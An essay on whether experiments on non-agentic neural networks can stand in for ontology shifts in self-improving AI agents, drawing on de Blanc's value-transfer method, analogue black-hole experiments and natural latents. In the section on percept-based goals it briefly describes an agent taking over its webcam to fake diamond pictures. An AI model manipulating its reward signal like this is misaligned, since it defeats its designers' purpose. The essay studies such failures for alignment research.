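# Can experiments on non-agentic networks stand in for ontology shifts in self-improving agents?

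## What is an ontology shift, and why study it in networks that are not agents?

In AI research, an ontology is the set of states, objects and concepts a system uses to model its world. A chess program's ontology consists of pieces on squares. An ontology shift is a change of world model that may leave old concepts with no obvious counterpart in the new model. For instance, eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist in the oxygen theory that replaced theirs. Such a change makes a system that only describes the world more accurate, but it may cause problems for a system with goals, because those goals may refer to things that are no longer in the model.

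Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a short paper from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is an early formal treatment of the problem. De Blanc counts any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal as an agent. He takes the goal to be a utility function, which gives each state in the agent's ontology a number, higher for better. In one of his examples, an agent that knows classical physics must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the utility function does too. If quantum mechanics replaces the agent's classical physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The utility function then lacks its inputs, and the agent cannot rank one plan above another until someone repairs the function. De Blanc calls this an ontological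 crisis.

A designer could prevent the crisis by never letting the agent change its model, but de Blanc remarks that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. A self-improving agent, which rewrites or replaces parts of itself, may discard its world model many times, and each time its goals have to carry over to the new one. Carrying a goal, reward function or preference from one ontology to another is called value transfer.

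### A map from the new model to the old

De Blanc uses a deliberately simple ontology, the finite state model. The world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent performs an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensory signal that depends on that state. A table of transition probabilities for each action (T) and one table of signal probabilities (A) specify the whole model. An ontology shift changes the set of hidden states, while the agent's possible actions and signals stay the same.

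Suppose the agent has a utility function U defined on the states of its old model, and now believes a new model. De Blanc proposes finding a map φ from the new model back to the old. The map runs in this direction because the agent's beliefs are now about new states, while U is defined only on old ones. The translated utility function is U ∘ φ, which applies φ first and then U. Since φ may spread a new state over several old ones, the utility of a new state is an average of old utilities, weighted by the probabilities that φ assigns.

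To choose among maps, de Blanc asks that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to an exact match. He expects near-matches because both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other. He makes this argument in one sentence, and much of the later case for experiments on simple networks elaborates on it.

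To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a companion map φ⁻¹ from the old model to the new, and adjusts the pair until each model can stand in for the other. If a state in the new model is translated into the old one, the old model is used to predict the result of an action, and the prediction is translated back, the answer should agree with the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should lead the agent to expect the same sensory signals. In symbols, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁ for every action, φT₁φ⁻¹ close to T₀, A₀φ close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. The search minimises the sum of the mismatches, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as the approximation gives too little probability to outcomes that the true distribution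 makes likely.

That sum does not include the utility function. The search compares two predictive models, and one composes the utility function with the resulting map only after the search is finished.

### Four cells become five

De Blanc tried the method on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor is a row of four cells. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that cell has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. Then it learns the corridor has five cells.

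Ten runs of a hill-climbing program, which starts from a random map and keeps making small improvements, produced several different solutions. The best run mapped the two end cells of the new corridor to the two end cells of the old one, and the second and fourth cells to the old second and third. The middle cell has no counterpart, and the map split it almost evenly between the old second cell (probability 0.503) and the old third (0.496). The table shows the translated utility for de Blanc's goal and, in the last column, the utility the same map would give for a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

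| New cell | Old equivalent under φ | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's goal maps to the right-hand end, as intuition suggests. This was an easy case, though, because the right end is one of the two places that the agent's sensors can tell from all others. A goal attached to the second cell becomes less precise, and the agent would now see about half the value in standing in a cell that did not exist when the goal was written. The method cannot determine whether that is a sensible interpretation of the goal or a mistake.

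Mapping to the other model and back shows the same loss. De Blanc observes that this round trip nearly recovers the starting point in both directions, which is true for the end cells but not for the new middle cell. The old model has no separate middle cell, so passing through it loses that distinction. An agent that starts in the middle has only a 0.276 chance of returning there and is more likely to come out in either neighbouring cell.

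De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. But no agent ever walks down the corridor in his example, which matters for the choice of experiments. In the use he imagines, the programmer writes a utility function for one comprehensible ontology, and an automatic procedure translates it to all the others before anyone switches the agent on. On that picture, value transfer is an operation on models, so one could study it in any system that has a model.

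### Goals about sensations, and goals about diamonds

An agent can avoid this problem if its goal is defined purely over sequences of percepts, the raw inputs to its sensors. The set of possible percepts stays the same as long as the sensors do, even when the agent's world model changes, so the goal keeps its meaning. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, has a goal of this kind: it always tries to maximise the numbers arriving on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, produced by an outside system that the agent may try to manipulate. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds through a webcam. The agent can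 take over the webcam and show itself pictures without making any diamonds.

The same entry gives the best-known version of the problem, the diamond maximiser. The task is to describe a program, with unlimited computing power if needed, that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks precise, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose that the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and that they restrict the agent to hypotheses in which atoms are fundamental. When the agent meets quantum phenomena, the sensible conclusion would be that carbon atoms are "really" nuclei with six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that no one has a formula for it. Under the programmers' restriction, the simplest explanation open to the agent is instead that a gigantic computer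 made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It therefore tries to maximise diamond in the imaginary universe that contains the computer. Even an agent that did rebind would face questions that its old goal didn't settle, such as whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, counts as carbon.

An ontology shift can happen without new physics. According to Arbital, an agent will probably find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers that they consist of something unexpected, and a new representation is enough to break a goal tied to the old one. This strengthens the case for modest experiments, because trained networks change their representations all the time.

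One commenter on the entry thinks the whole problem is an artifact of the example. The commenter argues that nobody would build a real system by writing down a model of the world and pointing to the diamonds in it. In the commenter's view, a system that had learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same learning mechanism to work out what the word refers to under a new theory. This is partly an empirical claim about learned concepts, which can be tested in a trained network but not in a corridor with hand-written cells.

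### Networks, narrow agents and general agents

A non-agentic network is a trained network that classifies, predicts or scores inputs but does not choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include an image classifier and a language model that only rates product reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A narrow agent, such as a program that plays Go, chooses actions toward a goal within one domain. A general agent plans and acts toward goals across many domains. Which category a network belongs to depends as much on how it is used as on how it is built. A language model that predicts the next word of a text is non-agentic, but the same model can be a general agent when it runs in a loop with a browser, a code interpreter and a standing instruction.

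A non-agentic network has no goal, so the experimenter supplies the value to be transferred. Suppose that people have labelled a few thousand texts as polite or rude. The experimenter passes the texts through a network and fits a probe, a simple function, usually linear, that computes a politeness score from the network's internal activity. This score corresponds to de Blanc's U. The experimenter then runs the same texts through another network, of a different size or design, and fits a map from its internal activity to that of the first network. This map corresponds to φ. Applying the map and then the probe gives a politeness score for the new network without training a new probe on its activity. The test is how well this score agrees with human labels on fresh texts. A variant uses a steering direction, a vector that pushes a network's output toward a concept when added to its internal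 activity. The experimenter transfers the direction to another network and checks whether it still pushes the output toward that concept.

This is essentially de Blanc's construction with vectors in place of cells. In the experiment, a researcher with access to both networks fits the map and can check it against labels. People worry about self-improving agents, which might do the translating themselves, guided only by their old goal and with a stake in the outcome. The politeness classifier has no such stake, and a failed transfer only makes its score wrong.

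### Research under a prohibition

Non-agentic networks are useful as a substitute because researchers may lose access to general agents. These agents are in wide use in late 2026, and researchers can, up to a point, experiment directly on how they handle a change of ontology. But in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* lists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent AI researchers, among the signatories. By September 2026 there were bills with the same aim in the United States and the United Kingdom, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

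The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has staff and rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these traits the ability to deceive humans and the ability of a system to modify its own functions. In November Casar also called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. A hostile opinion piece, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that the sponsors describe today's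 models as able to automate AI research, which is another of the listed traits. If that reading is right, researchers, like everyone else, would lose access to the leading general agents.

The pause would not affect small networks, which fall far below its threshold, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not stop all AI. Under a law of this kind, and especially one that prohibited general agents outright, alignment researchers could work only with narrow networks and theory. But the reports mention no minimum size for the precursor traits, so even a toy system built to study self-modification could be illegal because it modifies itself.

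Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that research on those terms would not be worth much. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so progress in alignment depends on researchers watching a system misbehave, intervening, and watching again. A pause breaks this feedback loop by confining them to old models. Belrose treats the years before the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment. The alignment community then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so it worked on theory, philosophical argument and the occasional toy experiment in reinforcement learning. In her view the results ranged from useless to harmful, since some of the theories misled people for years. She expects a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because researchers lack the evidence to refute them.

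Belrose was considering a fairly mild restriction, under which researchers would at least have kept GPT-4. A ban on general agents would leave them with less. But her history is weaker evidence against narrow networks than against pure theory. By her account, the earlier community ran few experiments of any kind, so its record is little guide to what years of systematic work on trained networks would yield. Her essay also contains an argument for studying narrow networks. She is optimistic about alignment largely because researchers can read and alter everything inside an artificial network, which they cannot do with a brain, and this is as true of an image classifier as of an agent.

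Arbital's entry on ontology shifts takes the opposing view, that some core problems can be studied without a general agent. A complete working solution would be entangled with the whole problem of building general intelligence, so the entry aims only for an analysis of utility rebinding that assumes unlimited computing power and isolates the ontology part of the problem. It also sketches toy problems in which one program learns a simple causal model of an environment, another finds the valued objects inside that model, and new information then changes the model. An agent that optimises those objects is also listed as a component, but the objects can be found without it. Belrose would presumably reply that this is how the last winter began. Experiments on trained networks are an attempt to escape the dilemma, because they can at least disprove a theory of value transfer, but they cannot on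 their own show that a theory which survives them also holds for a self-improving agent.

People who think that results from non-agentic networks would carry over to agents expect learners that model the same world to converge on roughly the same high-level concepts, whatever their architecture and whether or not they act. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to find the conditions under which it must be true. Natural latents are hidden variables that a learner can recover from separate parts of the data. If the hypothesis is true, a map between two classifiers is a small instance of the map that a self-improving agent would need.

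Sceptics reply that the experiments leave out three features that make the real case hard. The gap in capability between an agent and its distant successor may be far wider than that between any two networks in a laboratory today. An agent also acts on its concepts, which gives it opportunities to reinterpret its goals. And it may deliberately modify itself, including the part that holds the goal.

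## When can a simple system stand in for a different one?

The three objections attack different parts of a single inference. A testbed is a simple system on which researchers study a problem they expect in another system, the target. Here the testbed is a pair of non-agentic networks, and the target is a self-improving general agent. The inference from one to the other needs four premises:

1. The result holds in the testbed. For example, a politeness score carries over from one network to another.
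2. A stated mechanism produced the result. Perhaps politeness is such a strong pattern in human writing that both networks came to represent it, and the map between them works because it lines up the two representations.
3. The target has the same mechanism. The concepts in the agent's goal are strong patterns in the world, so its old and new world models both represent them.
4. Nothing else in the target overrides the mechanism.

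If all four are true, value transfer should work in the agent too. Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, call an experiment internally valid if it justifies beliefs about the system the experimenter manipulates, and externally valid if it justifies beliefs about a target the experimenter does not manipulate. A careful experimenter can establish premise 1, and often premise 2, in the laboratory, but external validity depends on premises 3 and 4.

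The worry about the capability gap is that premise 3 may be false and the mechanism may differ. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests thinking of a gain in capability as a change of world model, since a system can influence the world better as its model improves. On this view, a very large gain brings a very large ontology shift, or many in a row. A method that matches the concept of politeness between two networks of similar ability may not work across so large a change.

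The objection that agents reinterpret their goals mainly concerns premise 4. An agent might form the same concepts as its predecessor and still interpret its goal differently. A stronger version of the objection is that the concepts a thinker finds useful depend on what it wants, which would make premise 3 false as well. In *Natural abstractions are observer dependent*, a published conversation, one speaker doubts that a concept like pressure would be useful regardless of what one was trying to track. The other replies that the world limits which maps of it are good. If the first speaker is right, goals help shape an ontology, and a classifier without goals lacks part of the mechanism that shapes an agent's ontology.

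Deliberate self-modification also threatens premise 4. In *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that some public policies change the causal structure of what they act on, so an understanding that was correct beforehand no longer applies afterwards. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, retells Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village. The project allowed two rice crops a year, and at first everyone gained. But landowners had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours, and the customs that had bound the two groups together fell away. An agent that rewrites itself intervenes on its own structure in the same way, so a correct account of how it handles its goals today may not apply to the next version it produces.

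### The extrapolator's circle

Steel mainly asks how we can learn about one population by studying another. The simplest policy, which he calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason it should not. As Trott points out, this policy lets people extrapolate more freely the less they know about the two systems, because they know fewer reasons against it. The policy also gives no guidance once someone finds a difference.

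A more careful researcher would first check that the model resembles the target in the relevant causal respects. But this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. The check seems to require knowing how the cause works in the target, and anyone who knew that would not need the model. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, sets two requirements for any solution. The solution must justify extrapolation even where model and target differ in causally relevant ways, and it must show how limited information about the target can establish that the model is suitable.

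Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. A researcher works out the stages through which the cause produces its effect in the model, then compares the model with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. If any difference at an early stage must show up at a later one, the researcher need only check the later one.

His example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes liver cancer in rats but did not appear to do so in mice. People exposed to it had more cancer, but that was only a correlation, and a trial would have been unethical. Toxicologists therefore compared how the three species metabolise the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, and even faster in mice. In the next phase, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver, the surviving product bound to DNA and a characteristic mutation followed,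 which also appeared in human cells in a dish. The toxicologists concluded that the rat was the better model for humans without following the whole causal chain in a living person.

The corresponding chain for value transfer might have five stages. The new world model forms the concept, a map connects it to the old version, the system reads the goal through that map, the agent acts on the translated goal, and it keeps that goal the next time it rewrites itself. Researchers can study the first three stages in non-agentic networks. For something like the human cells in a dish, they can take the language model out of an existing agent, run it without its tools and standing instruction, and compare it with smaller networks. But process tracing depends on guessing correctly where differences will arise, and sceptics expect them in the last two stages, which a classifier does not have.

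The aflatoxin researchers also had the advantage of looking for the cause of existing cases, because people had already been exposed and fallen ill. Nobody has yet watched a self-improving agent go through a long series of ontology shifts, so here we have to predict. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's successful extrapolation*, argues that some extrapolative inferences are much harder than others. Predicting without any cases from the target is surely among the harder ones.

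### Black holes in the laboratory

Physicists have argued about whether a fluid can stand in for a black hole. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint thermal radiation. Thébault's *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) explains that a direct test is effectively impossible, because the radiation from a black hole with the mass of the Sun would be about a hundred million times colder than the cosmic microwave background. In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying a moving fluid instead. Sound in the fluid can obey equations of the same form as light near a black hole, and where the fluid flows faster than sound, no sound can escape upstream. Hawking's reasoning predicts thermal sound from the edge of this region, called a "dumb hole". In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting the effect in an ultracold gas.

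Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2014), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that such detections could confirm that real black holes radiate. Their argument needs an adequate model of the fluid, an adequate model of the black hole, a mathematical correspondence between the two models, and a reason to think that the differences between fluid and black hole don't matter. The main worry is that Hawking's derivation traces the radiation back to wavelengths so short that known physics breaks down. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold calculated in 2005 that, under certain conditions, the unknown physics at those scales makes almost no difference to the effect. Physicists call an effect universal when it hardly depends on the underlying material. On this argument, a fluid can stand in for a black hole if the effect is universal and experimenters find it in several unrelated materials.

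Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this argument is circular. It works only if the model used to derive the radiation describes actual black holes, and whether it does is what physicists hoped to find out by detecting the radiation. Crowther and colleagues think experiments on fluids can support the claim that anything accurately described by current black-hole theory will radiate, but not the claim that actual black holes radiate.

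Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, now joined by Stephan Hartmann, put their case in terms of probability in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016). Let X be the claim that the universality arguments hold, M the claim that the model describes black holes, and E the laboratory detection. In their scheme E bears on M only by way of X, and from that it follows that

P(M | E) − P(M) = [P(M | X) − P(M | not X)] × [P(X | E) − P(X)]

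The right-hand side multiplies the relevance of universality to black holes by the support that the experiment gives to universality. If both factors are positive, the experiment raises the probability of M, but never above P(M | X). Suppose a physicist puts M at 0.6 if universality holds and 0.2 if it doesn't, and thinks the two equally likely. The physicist's probability for M starts at 0.4 and can't exceed 0.6, however many fluids show the effect. In the paper's own analysis, too, even an extraordinarily large range of analogues would not be conclusive.

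The disagreement is about the first factor in the formula. Crowther and colleagues question whether X and M are linked at all, which amounts to asking whether that factor is above zero, and no experiment on a fluid can measure it. They compare a functionalist, who gives a probability of 0.75 to the claim that anything with a certain functional design is conscious, with a dualist, who gives it 0.01. Observing thousands of conscious humans would raise both probabilities, and with them the probability that the population of China as a whole would be conscious if it had that design, but the dualist will object that observing humans is not a way to find out whether that population would be conscious.

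Evans and Thébault defend analogue experiments against the objection that the argument from them must assume its conclusion has some chance of being true. They answer that every inductive argument assumes this, so it cannot be a fault in this one. They think the real worry is relying on a rule for inferring from one type of system to another when the rule itself is in doubt. Researchers can address this by finding an effect in one type of system, predicting it in a different type that they can also reach, and checking whether it occurs there. Each success gives them a reason, by ordinary induction, to trust the rule. Evans and Thébault call such support inductive triangulation. Their example is the interior of stars, which nobody can manipulate and from which no light reaches us directly. Particle accelerators and starlight gave physicists good grounds for their theory of the nuclear reactions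 there before they could detect neutrinos coming straight from the Sun's core.

The argument for analogue experiments isn't circular in a way that would disqualify it, but its strength depends on a link that the experiments don't test. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023), a later work that favours universality arguments, concedes that its account of the inference will seem to anyone sceptical of such arguments to have "all the benefits of theft over honest toil".

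Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, take a third position. They note that a universality theorem is evidence about black holes only if its conditions hold for black holes, which nobody has shown. But they think Crowther and colleagues demand too much. Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains because its wavy lines resembled the shadows of mountains on Earth, although nobody had confirmed that light travels in straight lines on the Moon. Nappo and Cangiotti follow the philosopher Mary Hesse, who held that an analogy is useful only if the known similarities are physical and not merely mathematical, they are relevant to the predicted similarity, and no known difference undermines the comparison.

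### Architecture independence as universality

In the argument for experimenting on networks, the natural abstraction hypothesis has the same role as universality, since it implies that a learner's concepts don't depend on its architecture. The objection of Crowther and colleagues also applies here. Experiments on classifiers can support the claim that goals survive an ontology shift in any system to which the hypothesis applies, but the claim that a self-improving agent is such a system needs separate support.

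Evans and Thébault's distinction between robust and universal effects helps to grade the evidence. An effect is robust if it survives changes of detail within one type of system, and universal if it survives a change of type. Comparing two image classifiers that differ only in width is a test of robustness. Transfer from an image classifier to a language model is stronger evidence of universality, and transfer from either to a program that plays Go is stronger still. Researchers could follow Evans and Thébault's remedy by predicting the result of each step from the one before and then checking it. They could also check general agents while those are legal. This would put them in a better position than the black-hole physicists, though the final step, to a system that repeatedly redesigns itself, would remain unchecked.

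*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains a universality theorem of sorts for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of numbers. Suppose two of these networks have different widths and depths and are trained on different data with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights after each small batch of examples. Every layer of one network will then represent an input in the same way as every layer of the other, except for a rotation. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) presents the same result and illustrates it with an experiment in which two networks were trained separately on randomly transformed images of handwritten digits and every pair of layers became perfectly aligned.

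The theorem's conditions limit how far it applies to agents. It covers only linear networks, while practically every network in use is nonlinear. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* leaves the extension to nonlinear networks to future work. A more important limit is that the agreement comes from the training method rather than the task, since infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well without being aligned. An agent that edited its own weights, or built a successor by some other procedure, would therefore fall outside the theorem even if its architecture stayed the same. Ziyin and Chuang identify at least six ways the agreement can break down.

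Networks do fairly well by Hesse's standard, though. A language model and an agent built around one share more than the form of their equations. They have the same parts and were produced by the same training on the same human text, which is plainly relevant to the concepts they contain. The sceptics' question is whether any difference between the two undermines the analogy.

### Carbon-13

Armstrong has argued that toy ontology shifts are misleading, not just weak, evidence. He imagines an agent trained to make diamonds. Its training examples label diamonds of carbon-12 as good, and other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements as bad. The agent then comes across carbon-13, which has one more neutron. It could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12 and count diamonds made of it as good, or treat it like the other elements and always count it as bad. Both policies fit every training example.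 Armstrong concludes that the problem has no solution, and that any method that gives an answer relies on a hidden assumption.

Armstrong thinks cases with more detail about the agent's goals are easier. If the agent makes diamonds for wedding rings, or to earn money for a company, that larger purpose determines whether carbon-13 will do. The agent's other goals can at least offer guidance. An agent that also loves beauty might accept carbon-13, and one obsessed with purity might refuse it. The agent or its designer may also have preferences about how to extend preferences to new cases. Armstrong therefore thinks there is no formula for ontology shifts. People have to decide how they want the agent to handle them, and a toy model leaves out the purposes, other goals and preferences they would use to decide.

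This matters more if such cases are common, and Armstrong thinks they are the norm. His slides *“Generalised” models* describe most changes of model as a refinement, in which one old possibility splits into several new ones, followed by an improvement in the probabilities. Splitting "carbon" into two isotopes is a refinement. De Blanc's method would presumably map both isotopes back to the old carbon and give both full value. But that answer comes from de Blanc's rule for choosing maps, not from anything in the goal.

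De Blanc's corridor seems to be a counterexample to Armstrong's suggestion that simple cases have no answer. The corridor has no larger purpose, but the right end of the new corridor is still the intuitive goal. In the old corridor, the right end was also the cell three steps from the left end. In the new one these are different cells, and the old utilities are consistent with either as the goal. People choose the right end because they assume that an end is a more natural goal than a number of steps, and this assumption is so widely shared that nobody notices it. So Armstrong's suggestion goes too far, but he is right that the answer comes from outside the data.

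But all learning from examples is underdetermined in this way. A few thousand labelled photographs of cats and dogs are compatible with endless rules that go wrong on the next photograph, and classifiers still learn the right one because their built-in bias towards some rules happens to suit the task. Underdetermination therefore can't show on its own that value transfer will fail. Experiments, including those Armstrong himself has pursued on concept extrapolation, can test whether networks extend a concept in the way people would want.

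### Can a finite set of labels be enough?

A related dispute is over whether ontology identification, the task of finding human concepts inside another system's model, can be automated. It began with a report by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, on how to get truthful answers from a powerful predictive model. In the report's main example, the model predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show. A second program, the reporter, reads the model's internal computations and reports whether the diamond is still there. People can label only the easy cases, and the reporter has to handle the others.

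One group of critics tried to show that this asks for too much. They required only that an automatic method's reporter never answer yes when the truth is no, and that it correctly answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set. A method that always met these seemingly modest requirements could be run repeatedly. Each round adds the new yes cases to the labelled set, trains a new predictor and reporter, and accepts a yes from either reporter. Neither reporter is ever wrong when it answers yes, so the combination isn't either. If a suitable predictor can always be found, the process stops only when the reporters can answer every case.

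The critics found this hard to believe, because in strange enough situations the right way to extend a concept depends on what people care about. Suppose a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog will starve because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond does no harm, and neither does moving or rotating the dog or the diamond. To know which changes to ignore, a system would have to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds. The labels covered only factual questions, so it is unclear how the system would have learned this.

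The critics admitted that they had no formal proof, and other researchers found several gaps. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a suitable predictor can always be found. Repetition also cannot create information, so whatever the later rounds discover must already follow from the original labels and the learner's built-in assumptions. Small errors would also add up. With 20 on-off switches there are about a million possible situations. If half of them are safe, and the method adds them one at a time with an error rate of one in 1,024, the chance of getting every one right is about 10⁻²²³. A reporter could also answer "ambiguous" in the strangest cases, and a planner could keep to situations where the answer is clear.

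After these replies, the argument shows only that an absolute guarantee, extended without limit, would need information that the labels may not contain. It no longer shows that automatic identification is impossible. Experimenters can measure how far beyond its labels a limited method that sometimes abstains can go before it fails, but only where someone knows the right answer. In an experiment on politeness, people can read and judge the new texts. But in the cases the critics had in mind, the system's ontology has gone beyond what people understand, so nobody can supply the labels needed to check it.

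### The uneven weight of success and failure

A transfer may succeed mainly because the testbed is easy, rather than because the networks share concepts. Two networks could rate the same texts as polite because both respond to words like "please" and "idiot". The transfer would be real, but shared concepts would not explain it, and premise 2 would fail. An experimenter can rule this out by choosing texts whose words are a misleading guide to their politeness, such as an icily courteous threat or an insult between friends.

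A failed transfer is also ambiguous because a small network may never have formed the concept. Fitting a new probe directly to that network, using human labels, can test this. If the new probe fails too, the experiment provides little evidence about transfer. If it succeeds where the transferred probe failed, the network did have the concept and the map failed to transfer it, though a larger network or a more flexible map might have done better.

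Either result is hard to extrapolate to larger networks. In the aflatoxin research, human cells showed more of the DNA damage than rat livers did, so the effect in rats could serve as a rough lower bound for people, although Trott notes that this compares cells in a dish with living animals. Success between small networks would similarly be a lower bound if transfer became easier as networks grew, but it would be closer to an upper bound if larger networks mostly added concepts with no counterpart in smaller ones. Researchers need to know whether transfer gets easier or harder with size before they can use small-network results as a bound.

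Some conclusions do not require extrapolation. One clean success refutes the claim that no value can survive a change of architecture without retraining, and one clean failure is enough to refute the claim that any two networks trained on the same data will share every concept. Existence proofs like these need only premise 1, that the result holds in the testbed. Crowther and colleagues accept such proofs in their own field, where they value analogue experiments as proofs of concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis is harder to refute this way because it predicts only that a wide range of learners will form roughly the same concepts, so one failure may be an exception.

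Any forecast of whether value transfer will work in a self-improving agent needs all four premises. Unlike a classifier, an agent could keep its old world model for reference, run experiments to find out what a concept refers to, or ask the people who gave it the goal.

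## What would guarantee that a concept survives a change of world model?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, that a wide range of learners in the same environment will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. An abstraction here is a summary that drops most of the detail and keeps what helps to predict other things. For example, an astronomer can predict the orbits of a star's planets from the star's mass and position and ignore the churning gas inside it.

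The hypothesis requires both that the world contain summaries of this kind and that learners end up using them. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world, and that it is a further, non-trivial claim that selection makes a system's internals reflect that structure. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research programme, similarly separates the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the "redundant information hypothesis", which is one mathematical description of what those abstractions are. Even if that description were correct, the overall hypothesis would be false if learners had no tendency to use the summaries it picks out.

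The mathematical half of this work is the more developed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two models can make exactly the same predictions and have entirely different internal structures, so agreement on predictions doesn't guarantee agreement on concepts. They ask what further condition would guarantee it.

### Same predictions, different hidden variables

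The setting has two agents, Alice and Bob. Each has a probability distribution over some observations and the hidden variables, called latents, that explain them. The observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as readings from two regions of a tank of gas. Alice's model uses a latent Λᴬ and Bob's uses Λᴮ.

To apply this to an ontology shift, let Alice be an agent before the shift and Bob the same agent afterwards. The goal refers to Λᴬ, and it keeps its meaning if some function gives the value of Λᴬ for every value of Λᴮ. Like de Blanc's map φ, this function maps the new model back to the old one.

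Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions. The first is agreement on observables, which means that both models give X₁ and X₂ the same joint distribution:

P(X₁, X₂ | Mᴬ) = P(X₁, X₂ | Mᴮ)

The second is mediation. In each model, the latent accounts for all the dependence between the two parts:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.

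A latent may also satisfy a third condition, redundancy, which means that each part of the observations is enough to determine the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In the approximate version, seeing either part leaves at most a small uncertainty ε about Λ, or H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε. H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

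A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any modest-sized region gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. The chaotic motion of the molecules wipes out other connections between regions that are not too close together, so the temperature also mediates between them.

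Many variables satisfy only one condition. Every small patch of a photograph of a bicycle's frame shows the frame's colour, but the patches also share the lighting, so the colour alone does not mediate between them. A complete list of the molecules' positions and speeds mediates between regions of the gas, but nobody could work it out from one region.

### Why a translation must exist

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

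The exact case has a short proof. Once the value of Λ is fixed, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single possible value. Fixing Λ therefore fixes Λ′. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, another presentation of the idea, compares the mediator to a pipe that is the only connection between two places, so any information present in both must have gone through it.

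Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption. If Alice's latent is redundant, then Bob's determines it, however different the two models look. Bob's latent may contain much more, but it includes everything in Alice's. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept, even if they represent it differently.

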